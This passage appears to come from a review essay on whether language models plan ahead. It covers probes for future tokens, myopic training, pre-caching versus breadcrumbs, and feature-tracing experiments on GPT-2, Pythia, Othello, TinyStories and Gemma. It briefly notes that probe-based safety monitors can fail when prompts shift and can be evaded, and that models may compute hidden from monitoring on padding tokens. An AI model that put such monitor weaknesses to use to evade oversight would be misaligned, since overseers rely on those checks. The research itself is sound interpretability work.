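The more serious limitation is that the intervention changed only one position. The original story was still in the context, with its activations intact, and the model could attend to it directly at later positions. Activations favoring "fox" might also have formed several tokens before the end of the prompt. This is plausible because in most of the models Ma and Rui tested on couplets, swapping activations at the first line's rhyming word changed the rhyme, while swapping them at the line break had almost no effect.

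Because the instruction has the same wording in every prompt, a follow-up experiment could replace the activations at all of its tokens with those from another prompt, leaving only the story's activations unchanged. If the model then produced the other prompt's animal, the preference for that animal must have been stored in the instruction's activations. If not, the model was probably still relying on the story when it produced the animal.

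### Ordinary text, eight tokens ahead

If models routinely selected words far in advance, probes should be able to read distant tokens in any kind of text. Ma and Rui checked this with the ordinary-text probes described above, as a control for their work on couplets. They trained the probes on 1,000 passages, tested them on another 200 (about 21,000 tokens) and compared the results with guesses based on token frequencies in the model's output.

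Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than predictions based on token frequencies at any layer in any of the three models. There were enough test tokens to keep the margin of error to about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain this result. The result is consistent with *Future Lens*, which found readable information up to four tokens ahead but tested no further.

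However, a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. A linear probe with hundreds of millions of weights has to learn a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens from 1,000 passages, in which most words hardly occur. The probe also has to predict the token at an exact position. Suppose a model has planned an upcoming mention of a rabbit but not its exact wording. "Rabbit" might then come seven tokens later in one passage and ten in another, and a probe for the eighth token would mostly miss it. Averaging over all positions could also hide a few where the model plans further ahead, such as paragraph breaks.

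The control supports only the claim that a linear probe trained on this much data can't decode an arbitrary word eight tokens ahead. That is enough to show that the probe's success on couplets isn't automatic.

A more powerful probe doesn't necessarily resolve the question. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial grammar with only 32 tokens, which removes the problem of rare words. Their probes were neural networks that could read every layer and every earlier position at once. The researchers still found the results inconclusive about how the model computes over long distances, and used a different method for their main analysis.

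### What a successful probe licenses

When a probe beats all of these baselines on new text, we can reasonably conclude that the activation contains accessible information about the later token. This result narrows down where to look for a plan, but it does not show whether the model has chosen the token or will ever use the information.

When text is predictable, a probe can predict a future token accurately even if the model hasn't chosen it yet. Suppose two models both put foxes in forest stories. One chooses the fox as soon as it has processed the prompt. The other represents only the forest setting at that point, and chooses the fox when it reaches the animal. A probe trained on examples from either model can learn to predict the fox from the forest setting, and will be equally accurate on both.

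Sampling would help to tell them apart. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same every time the model runs on that prompt, so it can't account for differences that random draws create between responses. If repeated sampling gives a fox half the time and a bear the other half, the activation hadn't determined which animal would appear, even if greedy decoding always produces the fox. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and suggest that later studies average over about ten samples or train probes to predict the whole distribution.

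Probes can also read information that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, even when the models had learned their word embeddings from scratch. A language model should be even more likely to hold information that a given sentence doesn't need, because it has trained on so many kinds of text. Breadcrumbs can also make a later token readable, since what a model computes for the next token may happen to reveal the later one.

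Probes can still be useful for prediction. A service could use an estimate of response length to allocate computing power, as Dong and colleagues propose, whether or not the model had planned the length. A safety monitor could use a probe that predicts harmful endings, even if the probe only picks up cues in the prompt. But a probe that depends on such cues may fail when they change. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlation for response length fell from 0.80 to 0.47 when the prompts came from a different dataset, and someone trying to evade a monitor could change the prompts much more.

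## Training a model without credit for helping later predictions

Researchers can use a probe to predict a later word from an activation, but the result doesn't show why the information is there. Training may have rewarded the model for preparing it (pre-caching), or the model may have needed the same information for its next token anyway (breadcrumbs). Wu and colleagues, who proposed these two hypotheses, compared them by training models without credit for helping later predictions. Such a model should predict text about as well as an ordinary one if breadcrumbs explain nearly all the useful early information, and worse if pre-caching matters.

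### Which part of the training signal rewards preparation

Training follows the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. To see where the credit comes from, pretend that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The loss on the prediction at position $j$ then depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, because of the causal mask:

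$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j)$$

Since the copies are really the same weights, the full gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate copies. It splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \underbrace{\sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i}_{\text{own prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i} \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j}_{\text{later predictions}}$$

With three positions there are six terms. Three link a position to its own prediction. The others link position 1 to the predictions at 2 and 3, and position 2 to the prediction at 3. With 64 positions, 64 terms link a position to its own prediction and 2,016 link a position to a later prediction.

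Myopic training drops the second sum. In the carrot couplet, the computation at the line break would still get credit for helping to predict "His", the first word of the new line, but not for making "rabbit" easier to predict at the end.

The myopic model can still read its earlier activations. When a position attends to earlier ones, Wu and colleagues give it a copy of the earlier activations that the gradient can't flow back through. The gradient still reaches the weights that turn those activations into keys and values, so the model can learn how best to read them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a stricter version that stops the gradient after the model has computed the keys and values, so later predictions don't train those weights through earlier positions either.

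Even ordinary training gives credit only for computation that helps predict the training text. That text is fixed, so the gradient doesn't reward the model for choosing words that make the rest easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this being "consequence-blind", and distinguishes it from optimising only for the next token, since ordinary training optimises accuracy over the whole sequence.

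### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Wu and colleagues call weights $\tilde\theta$ myopic if no other weights would do better at the current position, given the activations that $\tilde\theta$ has already produced at earlier ones:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

Only the last argument varies. If all of them varied together, the minimisation would also reward earlier positions for helping later ones. The myopia gap compares the best myopic weights with the best weights of any kind:

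$$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta \text{ myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta) \; - \; \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta, \dots, \theta)$$

This gap measures how much a given architecture needs pre-caching to predict a given kind of data. It can't be negative, and a value near zero means that the model could do almost as well without pre-caching.

The local myopia bonus is about one particular trained model, with weights $\theta^*$:

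$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big)$$

Here the trained model supplies all the earlier activations, and new weights trained only for the current prediction replace the model's own at the current position. The bonus is how much the new weights can improve that prediction, so it estimates how much worse the model's current predictions are because its weights also help later ones.

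A second measure is useful because a small gap could be the difference between two large effects. Suppose removing credit for helping later predictions improved present predictions by 0.50 and made later ones worse by 0.55. The gap would be only 0.05, even though the ordinary model used much of its capacity to prepare for later predictions.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches myopic weights under certain conditions. One is that the loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Another is, roughly, that each prediction depends more on the weights at its own position than on those at earlier positions. The loss of a real neural network isn't bowl-shaped, so the proof makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it finds the best myopic model. The gaps below are differences between trained models, and they estimate the gap that the definition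 describes.

### A task that requires preparation

Before turning to language, Wu and colleagues built a task in which preparing early has an obvious benefit. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number $x_n$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

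The model only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it has to add up a sine for each of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on.

For example, suppose the previous ten numbers were 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.5, 1.0, −0.7, 0.4, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.1, and the current one is 0.6. If the switch is off, the answer is 0.6. If it is on, the answer is sin(1) + sin(2) + sin(−3) and so on up to sin(−1), or about −0.62. Neither answer uses sin(6), the sine for the current number, which is needed only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions.

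The model is a transformer with two layers. An efficient solution is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer at every position, whether or not any prediction will use it. Attention in the second layer can then collect the ten stored sines and add them. Without stored sines, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers, and its one small MLP has to compute the whole sum from them in a single step, which is much harder. Even keeping the ten numbers separate would be difficult, because each layer has only two attention heads and a head returns a weighted average.

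Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. They report the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does, and divide it by $p$ because the sum is needed only a fraction $p$ of the time. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26 on this measure.

| $p$ | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Chance that a stored sine is never needed |
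|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

The ordinary model almost solves the task, while the myopic one does little better than always answering zero. The top row is the most striking, because the ordinary model learned to store sines even when nine out of ten would never be used. (The last column is simply $(1-p)^{10}$.)

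Linear probes confirmed how the ordinary model does the task. After the first layer, its activations contained the current sine but none of the earlier ones. After the second, the ten earlier sines all appeared along a single direction, as expected if the model keeps only their sum. A linear probe couldn't have computed the sines from the inputs itself, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have a correlation below $10^{-20}$.

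The myopic model seems unlikely to have improved suddenly with longer training. One of the researchers, quoted in the summary *Distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), says that its loss stayed at its starting level for the whole run, while the ordinary model's loss was near zero for most of it.

Transformers can learn to pre-cache, and here they learn it because training gives them credit for helping later predictions. How much they pre-cache on ordinary text depends on how often doing so improves later predictions.

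### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a dataset built around web searches, with each sequence cut to 64 tokens. They trained the ordinary and myopic models, plus a baseline model with no access to earlier activations. To estimate the local myopia bonus, they also trained a "local myopic" model, which reads earlier activations from the frozen ordinary model.

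| Model | What it can read from earlier positions | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own activations, trained with credit for later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own activations, trained without that credit | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | Activations from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No past activations | Nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 and the estimated local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 (from 5.33 to 3.28), and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. By these figures, most of GPT-2's gain from its earlier activations comes from breadcrumbs, which is how Wu and colleagues interpret the result.

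I put more weight on the 0.12 than they do. It means the ordinary model gives the true next token about 13% more probability, as a geometric average. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026), going from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered an ordinary transformer's loss by 0.21. The data and text lengths differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pre-caching lowers the loss by more than half as much as nearly tripling the model's size.

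The gap also varies with position. When Wu and colleagues tested both models on text from books, the myopic model did better on the first few tokens, where it could use all its computation for the next prediction and there was little earlier text to draw on. It fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. Averaged over positions, the loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one.

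A local myopia bonus of 0.02 suggests that the ordinary model makes its present prediction only slightly worse, but it may still prepare substantially for later ones. If a model has spare room in its residual stream and spare capacity in its layers, it can store a likely rhyme at the line break with almost no effect on its present prediction. The local myopic model even benefits from such stored information, because it reads the ordinary model's activations. The 0.02 figure also comes from only one training run, so the best possible weights might do somewhat better.

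### Multiplication

The same GPT-2 architecture gave a very different result on arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained it on 10 million multiplications of numbers with up to eight digits, with each digit as a separate token. They wrote each number with the units digit first and padded it with zeros to a fixed length. For example, if the numbers are padded to four digits, 73 becomes "3 7 0 0" and 45 becomes "5 4 0 0". Their product, 3285, is padded to twice that length and becomes "5 8 2 3 0 0 0 0".

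An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Both models were perfect when neither number had more than four digits, and both failed completely when both numbers had eight. In between, the myopic model did much worse than the ordinary one. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model.

At the two zeros after "5 4", the model has already seen both numbers, and the next token is easy to predict. An ordinary model can use those positions to start on the multiplication, but a myopic model gets no credit for doing so. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such zeros by training on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros raised the ordinary model's accuracy on five-by-five-digit products to 99% but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%.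 The researchers suspect that the longer input made it harder for the myopic model's attention to find the relevant digits.

This looks like good evidence of pre-caching in a task with real tokens. It also matters for monitoring, because the model does the computation while reading meaningless zeros. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to understand for this reason, but myopic training greatly reduced accuracy on this task.

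### Larger models

To test whether the gap depends on model size, Wu and colleagues used eight models from the open Pythia family, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From 70 million parameters up, the gap in loss grew with size, and among the larger models the gap on standard benchmarks grew too. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

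The trend is plausible, but the experiment has a weakness that the GPT-2 one doesn't. The Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training, because 10 million short sequences are too few to train the larger ones from scratch, so myopic training had to remove whatever pre-caching they had learned. The measured gap is too small if some pre-caching survived, and too large if the models lost it but hadn't yet learned the best myopic alternative, and a large model might have more to relearn.

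The training settings also changed with model size. Wu and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences for the smallest models and 64 for the largest, so the largest got eight times as many updates, at a lower learning rate. The two kinds of training used identical settings at each size, so the comparison is fair for any one model. But the growth in the difference between them from one size to the next could partly reflect how far the extra training moved each model from its starting point.

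They also measured the two parts of the gradient directly, using saved checkpoints from the original training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The part that comes from a position's own prediction was larger throughout. This fits with the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but a smaller part can still affect what a model learns if it consistently points in the same direction. In the sine task with $p = 0.01$, the model learned to prepare for the sum even though it came up at only one position in a hundred.

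### What a small gap can hide

The myopia gap is an average over every token in the data, and most tokens don't need preparation. Suppose one token in 200 is like the last word of a couplet, and preparing for it lowers its loss from 2.5 to 0.5. That adds only 0.01 to the average gap. A model could therefore plan every rhyme it writes and still have a small myopia gap on web text. The multiplication results show how much the choice of data matters, since the architecture was the same as in the text experiment.

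The average myopia gap is even less informative about writing because, under teacher forcing, it measures how well the models predict lines that someone else wrote. It doesn't show whether a myopic model could write a line that leads to its own rhyme.

The texts were also only sixty-four tokens long, which is a few sentences. That is too short to include a function in a program that depends on a choice made a page earlier. The gap grew with position within those sixty-four tokens, so a test on longer texts might well find a larger gap. It could also level off, if nearly all useful preparation is for the next few dozen tokens.

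A more basic problem is that the gap between two models doesn't show how either one works. If the best myopic model predicts text as well as the best ordinary one, pre-caching isn't necessary for that performance, but an ordinary model may still do it. Finding out whether a particular model pre-caches requires experiments on its activations.

A large myopia gap is not safe evidence of planning either. Rofin and colleagues point out that useful circuits often need two layers of attention, where the first stores information that only the second will use. Their example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Barack Obama" and "Barack" appears again, an early layer will have marked the position of "Obama" as following "Barack", and a later layer uses the mark to find "Obama" and predict it again. A model might make such marks purely for later use, which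 would count as pre-caching, but they are closer to an index than to a plan. Removing credit for later predictions also makes such circuits harder to learn, so part of any myopia gap may not come from choosing words in advance.

A reviewer of the *Distillation* summary asked whether training the myopic model for the same number of steps put it at a disadvantage. A member of the research team replied that any such disadvantage could only widen the gap, which would make the small gap for GPT-2 stronger evidence for the breadcrumbs reading, in which the model does little pre-caching. This is right for the average loss, but it doesn't help with rare tokens.

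### Tests since 2024

Rofin and colleagues found a much bigger effect in the closest replication, which used very small models and 64-token extracts from children's stories. Their myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. Their stricter way of blocking the gradient may explain some of the difference from the GPT-2 result.

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports a related experiment on another architecture, which stores a representation of each sentence in a memory that the model can read when predicting later sentences. Blocking the gradient where the model writes to the memory raised perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0, which is an increase of about 0.16 in the loss (the logarithm of perplexity). This increase is less surprising than the GPT-2 result, because the memory exists only to help predict later sentences, and blocking the gradient removes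 the signal that teaches the model what to store there.

Monea and colleagues ran the largest of the related tests, with models of 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, texts of up to 4,096 tokens and 20 billion tokens of training data. They tested whether preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one, but didn't remove credit for later predictions. To separate the two tasks, they inserted a dummy token after every real token and had the model make its prediction there. Later positions could always access the activations at the real tokens, but those at the dummy tokens were dropped after 64 steps. This left the real tokens mostly free to store information for later predictions.

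The separated models had a lower loss than the ordinary models at every size, by 0.042 for the smallest and 0.068 for the largest. Some of this gap came from the extra step of computation that a dummy token gives the model. Monea and colleagues measured that part with a control that had the same dummy tokens and the same amount of computation, but predicted and stored information in the same place. The control improved on the ordinary model by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separation itself therefore lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every size. Nearly all the growth in the gap with model size came from the extra step, so it gives little support to the Pythia trend, in which the conflict gets worse with scale.

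Even a benefit of 0.02 is evidence that predicting the next token competes with preparing for later ones. The main results come from one run per model, but Monea and colleagues repeated a shorter comparison three times at 131 million parameters and found the advantage statistically significant. The 0.02 benefit also matches the local myopia bonus for GPT-2. The two numbers measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but both are small, which suggests that preparing for later tokens makes a model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Neither number measures how much the model prepares.

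None of these experiments repeats the Pythia comparison without its main flaw. Doing so would require training models of several sizes from scratch on texts of thousands of tokens, with and without credit for helping later predictions. It would also help to report the gap between the two versions separately for tokens where preparation should matter most, such as rhymes, the last lines of proofs and calls to functions defined much earlier.

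## Tracing single features to the training signal that produced them

The myopia gap compares whole models, so it can't show why a particular feature exists. Rofin and colleagues trace single features back to the training signal that produced them. They focus on features that are useless for the next token, meaning that an optimal predictor of that token could do without them. Pre-caching and a mechanism they call circuit sharing can both produce such features.

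### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

Circuit sharing happens because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a computation helps at one position, training strengthens it everywhere, including positions where its result isn't useful.

Suppose a model improvises the carrot couplet. At "starving", it combines the sound of "grab it" with the topic of carrots and gets "rabbit". The same weights also run at the line break, where the sound and the topic are already available, so they might produce a "rabbit" feature there too. A probe would then find the rhyme at the start of the line, even though training never rewarded the model for having it there.

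To separate the possible causes, Rofin and colleagues pick one activation, at position $i$ and one layer, and sort the training signal by the route it takes to the weights:

- The direct signal comes from the prediction of the next token and passes through the chosen activation.
- The pre-cached signal comes from later predictions and passes through the chosen activation, because later positions attended to it.
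- The shared signal takes every route that bypasses the chosen activation.

The calculation relies on a standard trick called a stop-gradient. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with the chosen activation treated as a fixed number, so that no credit flows through it. The difference between their gradients is the credit that does flow through it, and the full gradient splits exactly into

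$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \left( \nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}} \right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

Some of the benefit that Wu and colleagues attribute to breadcrumbs in GPT-2 may come from circuit sharing instead. Myopic training removes the pre-cached signal but leaves the weights shared, so a myopic model can still have features that help later positions but not the positions where they occur.

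### Measuring the influence of each signal

The next step is to work out how much each signal contributed to a given feature. Rofin and colleagues compare the feature's strength $s$ on a text at some point in training, with weights $\theta$, with its strength in the finished model, with weights $\theta^*$:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( s_{\theta} - s_{\theta^*} \right)^2$$

A signal's influence is the rate at which it shrinks this mismatch. Suppose the strength is 2 now and 5 in the finished model, so the mismatch is 4.5. If the direct part of an update alone would raise the strength to 2.5, the mismatch would fall to about 3.1, so the direct signal has a positive influence. A signal that pushes the strength away from 5 has a negative influence.

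The researchers have to train the model twice, because the feature directions they compare with come from the finished model. They find these directions by fitting linear probes after the first run. Then they retrain the model from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, and add up each signal's influence over all the updates.

A large influence doesn't prove that the feature depended on that signal, since another signal might have produced it anyway. Rofin and colleagues therefore also train models with signals removed. Myopic training removes the pre-cached signal. They limit circuit sharing by using one set of weights for positions up to a chosen point and another set after it.

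### Two toy tasks

They first tried this on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens, for example B A C A C B A B B C.

In the Majority task, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most frequent, which here is B. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often followed A. C followed A twice and B followed it once, so the answer is C. For this task, a model needs one attention layer to mark the tokens that come after an A and a second to collect them.

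At the first ten positions the next token is random, so neither "the most frequent token so far" nor "the previous token was A" helps predict it. Probes recovered these features least reliably from models trained with neither pre-caching nor sharing between the two halves. Restoring either one improved the probes' performance, so a model can learn a feature at these early positions even if training never rewards it for preparing for later tokens.

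The models differed in how well they used the feature. All of them solved Majority, or nearly did. On Conditioned Majority, the ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, while the myopic ones reached only 76%, with or without shared weights. Myopic training doesn't reward a model for marking tokens for use only by a later layer at a later position.

The influence measure did less well on this task. When the two halves had separate weights, it attributed the "previous token was A" feature to pre-caching, as expected. When they had ordinary shared weights, it showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect those models had learned some shortcut. Every normal language model has shared weights, so this result is a reason for caution about the measure.

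### Othello

In the board game Othello, players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Earlier researchers found that a transformer trained only to continue lists of moves represents the state of the board. Later work found gaps in this representation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that when researchers trained such a model further to output the board, the model often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves.

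Rofin and colleagues can explain both findings. They trained a six-layer model on about five million games of random legal moves. They call an occupied square useful if switching the colour of its disc would change which moves are legal next. Probes decoded useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each signal over training.

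| Signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Useless squares get no detectable direct signal, which explains why the model represents them worse. The model still learns them because the other two signals are positive.

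The size of the shared signal is the most important result for judging whether a model plans. At the midpoints of the intervals, the shared signal accounts for about 6.4 of the total influence of 7.2 on useless squares, and pre-caching for only about 1.8 (these add up to more than the total because the direct signal is slightly negative). So most of what the model knows about squares that don't matter yet seems to be a side effect of computing squares that do. If someone found such a feature with a probe and concluded that the model was preparing for later moves, they would be mostly wrong about where the feature came from.

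Even the pre-cached part is closer to memory than to planning. The moves in these games are random, so there is no strategy to learn, but a disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal ten turns later. The evidence also comes from only one training run and the 16 central squares, and the researchers describe the results for individual squares as quite noisy.

### Children's stories

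Rofin and colleagues trained ten myopic and ten ordinary models, each with four layers, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 3.29 for the myopic models and 2.53 for the ordinary ones.

They then checked which features the myopic models had lost. Twenty of the features they tested were syntactic, such as whether a word is a noun or the subject of its sentence. Probes could read nearly all of these about equally well from both kinds of model, and the direct signal had more influence on them than the pre-cached one at every layer. This makes sense because a word's grammatical role helps predict the next word.

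The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token appeared. The models received only 64-token extracts that started at random points, so they had to infer this from the content. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached signal influenced this feature more than the direct one did, and it began to matter only partway through training. The feature could well help predict many later words, but it doesn't represent any particular one.

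Rofin and colleagues conclude from the difference in loss on existing stories that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. They didn't compare the coherence of stories that the two kinds of model wrote, and none of the features they tested accounts for a difference of 0.76.

### Why the gap is so much larger than for GPT-2

On geometric average, the ordinary TinyStories models gave the true next token more than twice the probability that the myopic ones did. For GPT-2, where the gap was 0.12, the ordinary model's probability was about 13% higher. The two experiments differed in several ways, and nobody has tested those differences separately.

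The most likely cause is the stricter gradient block that Rofin and colleagues describe. With it, the weights that compute keys and values learn only from each position's attention to itself, so gradients from later predictions can't train what the model passes on from earlier positions. A model trained this way may fail to use even the breadcrumbs that are there. If so, part of the 0.76 measures poor reading of earlier activations rather than a lack of preparation.

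The TinyStories models also had much shorter training, on about a million extracts, counting repeats, compared with 4.6 million for GPT-2. The myopic models were behind from very early on, but a thousand updates are too few to tell whether they would have caught up.

Depth may matter too, because a four-layer model has less room than a twelve-layer one to compute what earlier positions didn't. But small size can't be the whole explanation. In the Pythia experiments, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, so if the trend extends to smaller models, a tiny one should have a small gap.

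Children's stories repeat the same few names and objects, and a model can predict a repeated name with an induction head. The Conditioned Majority task needs a similar two-layer circuit, and myopic models couldn't learn it. Much of the gap could therefore come from myopic models being less able to copy from earlier in the story.

Finding out would take fairly little compute. One could train the same small model on each dataset with each way of blocking the gradient, and report the gap separately for words that have already appeared in the text.

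### A test for finished models

Retraining a large model just to trace its features would cost far too much. Rofin and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature at position $i$, run the model on the same text and measure how much each later prediction changes. Their measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, then

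$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

where $w$ is the feature's direction. A high $Q(w)$ means that the feature affects later predictions much more than the next one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a "rabbit" feature at the line break of the carrot couplet, and removing it changes the predictions like this:

| Token | His | hunger | was | like | a | starving | rabbit |
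|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change (invented) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The changes after "His" add up to 0.50, so $Q(w)$ is 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, and the feature looks pre-cached.

Suppose another model is about to write "an accountant", and that removing its "accountant" feature changes the prediction of "an" by 0.40 and of "accountant" by 0.20 (these numbers are also invented). $Q(w)$ is 0.5, so the feature looks direct, even though it represents a later word just as the "rabbit" feature does. Hanna and Ameisen count this kind of case as planning, so a low $Q(w)$ can't rule planning out.

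Another problem with the couplet is that the text stays fixed during the test, so the model still reads "like a starving" after losing its early "rabbit" feature. It may be able to recover the rhyme from those words. If the change at "rabbit" were 0.03 instead of 0.34, $Q(w)$ would fall from 25 to 9.5, even if the feature had been essential when the model wrote the line.

$Q(w)$ is also sensitive to small denominators. If the change at "His" were 0.0002, $Q(w)$ would be 2,500, even though the effect on the rest of the line would be the same. Rofin and colleagues average the ratio over several texts for each feature, so one text with a tiny denominator can dominate the average.

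They give a mathematical justification for the test. Close to the finished model's weights, $Q(w)$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. The derivation treats the effects as linear and assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly. As they point out, the derivation applies only near the end of training and doesn't recover the feature's history. $Q(w)$ also omits the shared signal entirely, which is a serious omission given how large that signal was in Othello.

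### Which features score high in Gemma 2 2B

Rofin and colleagues applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a type of sparse dictionary that reconstructs the same activation it reads. For each of its roughly 16,000 features, they found texts that activate the feature strongly, removed it where its activation peaked, and recorded the effect on the tokens that followed within a window of ten. They then dropped features with little effect, which left 14,565.

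A feature for class and method definitions in computer code had the highest $Q(w)$, about 13,700. Others near the top responded to control-flow statements, software licences and colons. The feature with the lowest value, 0.002, was also a code feature, for HTML and CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets. A feature for the article "An" was also near the bottom, at 0.011. Features related to code, maths or text structure had a wider spread of values than the rest.

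Steering experiments partly supported the link between high scores and code. When the researchers added high-scoring features to the model's activations, the model wrote more code and punctuation than average. They saw no such effect for low-scoring features.

A model that predicts code needs features with delayed effects because it has to keep track of an open class definition for many lines, even when the next token is just a name or a bracket. This tracking helps the model prepare for later tokens, but it doesn't require the model to have chosen what will go inside the definition.

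### Whether readable future tokens come from breadcrumbs

The last experiment connects these scores to the probing results. If probes can recover later tokens because models pre-cache them, the features with high $Q(w)$ should be the ones that make those tokens recoverable.

To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps, much like the probes in *Future Lens*, to read later tokens from Gemma's activations at distances of up to five tokens. They found the directions in activation space that each map relies on most and measured how closely each feature aligns with them. This alignment correlated negatively with $Q(w)$ at every distance, so features with mostly delayed effects contributed less to reading later tokens than features that help with the next one.

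Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning. The first claim is reasonable for the kind of look-ahead they measured. In ordinary text, common phrases and local grammar account for much of what anyone can predict a few tokens ahead, and the features that predict the next word of a phrase often predict the word after it.

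The conclusion about planning goes too far.

The maps learn from general text, where capturing frequent patterns reduces their training loss most. If a rhyme feature matters at one token in 10,000, a map can ignore it with almost no increase in loss. Its main directions would then leave the feature out, however reliably the feature predicts how a line ends. A negative correlation across 14,565 features is also compatible with a few dozen that have a high $Q(w)$ and do represent later words, and those few would be the ones of interest for the question of planning.

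The result could also depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that in text from an artificial grammar, a model's early computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, it also contained comparatively more information about distant tokens. We would learn little about the path-finding case from a map trained on web pages and books.

Distance is another limitation. A map that reaches five tokens ahead can't detect a rhyme seven tokens away, and a ten-token window misses any effect on a function call fifty tokens later. Models use information from that far back. When Monea and colleagues stopped their models from reading stored activations more than 64 tokens old, loss increased. Some of that information is surely just memory of the earlier text, but a test that stops at ten tokens can't measure how much.

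Finally, the argument treats planning as a kind of pre-caching, but the "accountant" feature is a counterexample. If every readable future token came from a feature like that, the correlation would still be negative even though the model would be planning all the time.

A better test would use places where a later word constrains what comes before it, such as the second lines of couplets. Researchers could train the map only on those places, remove a feature, and let the model rewrite the rest of the line. If the features that reveal the rhyme still mattered only for the next token, that would be much stronger evidence against planning than a result averaged over ordinary text.

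## Changing a later word by editing an earlier activation

Researchers can test whether a model writes towards a particular word by changing the early representation of that word and having the model write the line again. Lindsey and colleagues did this by editing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and having it rewrite the carrot couplet, and much of the later work on planning builds on their result. Rofin and colleagues instead kept the text fixed when they removed features from Gemma.

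### Ablation, steering and activation patching

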